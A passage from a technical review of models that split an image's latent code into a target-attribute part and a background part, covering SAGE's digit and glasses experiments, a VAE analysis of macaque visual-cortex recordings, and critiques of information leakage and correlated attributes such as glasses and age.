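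5. **Contrast.** A further loss makes the w recovered from a swapped image resemble the original w more than any z in the batch, and likewise for z.

The encoder of w initially outputs exactly zero, so w acquires content only when a loss requires it. To erase Ana's glasses, the model decodes z_Ana alone, and to transfer them to Carl, it decodes z_Carl + w_Ana.

The clearest test uses ImageNet photographs onto which Liang and colleagues pasted handwritten digits, so that they could compare the result of erasing a digit with the original photograph. The erased images had an FID of 1.89, against 1.78 for ordinary reconstructions, so erasing added very little error. A probe on w identified the digit with 95.0 per cent accuracy. Without the swapping loss, this fell to 12.3 per cent, little better than guessing among ten digits. Without the sparsity penalty on target images, w held much more information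 about the scene, and a probe on it identified the photograph's ImageNet category with 30.2 per cent accuracy instead of 4.5.

For faces, the reconstruction FID was 1.65, compared with more than 120 for earlier contrastive models with a decoder. A probe on w distinguished reading glasses from sunglasses with 98.3 per cent accuracy, although training used no labels for the type of glasses. The codes of people automatically but wrongly labelled as wearing glasses, often because of face paint or shadows from a hat, also formed a separate cluster. Liang and colleagues checked all 3,437 test images in the target set and corrected 125 labels, including those of 39 people who wore no glasses.

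Their evidence for transfer between faces is weaker. In the published pictures, thick black frames move to a new person whose face and surroundings stay the same, but there are no judge or identity scores for these swaps. The grid in w also stores the frames' position. Transfer works if the eyes are in about the same place in both photographs, but frames from a frontal portrait may not fit a face that is turned away.

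Liang and colleagues also tested whether w encodes the donor's face by training a diffusion model to generate new portraits from a version of w without the positions. The portraits showed the right type of glasses in 96.6 per cent of cases, and their average similarity to the donor's photograph was 0.47. With the unsplit code h as input, the similarity was 0.78, and the model almost copied the donor. So w contains much less information about the donor than h does, though the experiment doesn't rule out that w contains information besides the type of glasses.

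### Label-guided groups in the visual cortex

Attribute subspaces can also help to interpret measurements. *Uncovering Semantic Selectivity of Latent Groups in Higher Visual Cortex* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applied one to recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. The recordings were from two macaques, with 58 channels in one and 110 in the other, that looked at 5,760 greyscale images of objects in eight categories.

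Their VAE compresses the neural activity, not the image, into four groups of six numbers. Labels for the object's rotation guide w₁ and labels for its category guide w₂, while z₁ and z₂ have no labels. With r for the recorded activity, training maximises

```
E[ log p(r|w,z) ]  +  E[ log p(y|w) ]  −  KL( q(w,z|r) ‖ p(w,z) )
   −  β KL( q(w,z) ‖ q(w₁) q(w₂) q(z₁) q(z₂) )
```

The last term penalises dependence between the groups. With the labels and this penalty, the model explained 76.6 per cent of the variance in one animal's activity, slightly less than the 78.6 per cent explained by an ordinary VAE.

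To see what a group encodes, Wang and colleagues shift its six numbers and turn the result into a picture. A plain decoder tends to average away subtle differences, so they use a diffusion model. The model adds noise to the image that the animal saw, then removes it step by step. At each step, a second network, trained to pick out which of several codes belongs to a given image, steers the image towards a better match with the shifted code.

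Shifting w₁ rotated objects without changing their category. Shifting w₂ could turn a face into a strawberry, but with the plain decoder it did not change the category. Shifting the unlabelled groups changed details within a category. z₁ mostly affected faces and strawberries, while z₂ mostly affected cars and tables.

The same shift in w₁ turned faces clockwise and cars anticlockwise, which resembles the reference ambiguity that Szabó and colleagues found in rendered chairs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the codes lie on a doughnut-shaped surface, with different objects on opposite sides. A simpler possible explanation is that training never required the direction of rotation to agree between categories.

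Training used labels to make w₁ encode rotation, so its effect on rotation is expected. This effect confirms that the recordings contain rotation information, but not that the cortex represents rotation separately from category. The unlabelled groups are more informative on this question, but they are harder to interpret because the diffusion model can add any detail that makes an image plausible. A change of gaze or texture in the picture may therefore not have been present in the neural activity.

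### Leakage and correlated attributes

Pretrained parts make edited faces sharper and easier to recognise, but a clean split still depends on the added losses. In the model of He and colleagues, a linear probe on z detected glasses with 75 per cent accuracy without adversaries. The dataset adversary lowered this to 60 per cent and the second adversary to 52, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A nonlinear probe might still detect glasses more accurately.

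SAGE has no adversary on z itself. Like DisCoVR, it is assessed on images decoded from z, which can lack the attribute even when z still encodes it. A probe identified the pasted digit from z with 33.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 32.8 per cent from the unsplit code h, even though the digit was gone from the decoded image. The true leakage could be larger, because the probe identified only about a third of the digits from h, which must encode nearly all of them for the decoder to draw them. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives a clean w but does not remove all the target information from z. The remaining information hardly matters for erasing the attribute with the same frozen decoder, but it would matter to anyone who used z as a code free of the attribute.

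Better generators do not solve the problem of correlated attributes either. In the FFHQ training sets of He and colleagues, wearing glasses and being old have a correlation of 0.30. A probe on w predicted age with 63 per cent accuracy, which they interpret as age leaking into w. But if half the people are old, glasses alone would predict age with 65 per cent accuracy, so even a w that encoded only glasses could produce this result. Testing the probe only on people with glasses would show whether age leaks into w.

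In the glasses model, z also seems to have lost some information about age. A probe on z predicted age with 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 or 91 per cent in models that separated gender, head pose or smiles. This is consistent with the adversary removing age because it helps to predict glasses. The evidence is not conclusive, because the model that separated age also lost information about gender, even though age and gender were uncorrelated in its training data.

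The digit experiment with SAGE avoids this problem because Liang and colleagues pasted the digits at random. But their face images and labels come from the same sources as those of He and colleagues, so glasses are probably correlated with age there too. A discriminator trained on target images may accept a face with glasses more readily if it also has wrinkles, which would reward the encoder for putting wrinkles into w. He and colleagues leave balanced sampling to future work, and Liang and colleagues do not report a test for age.
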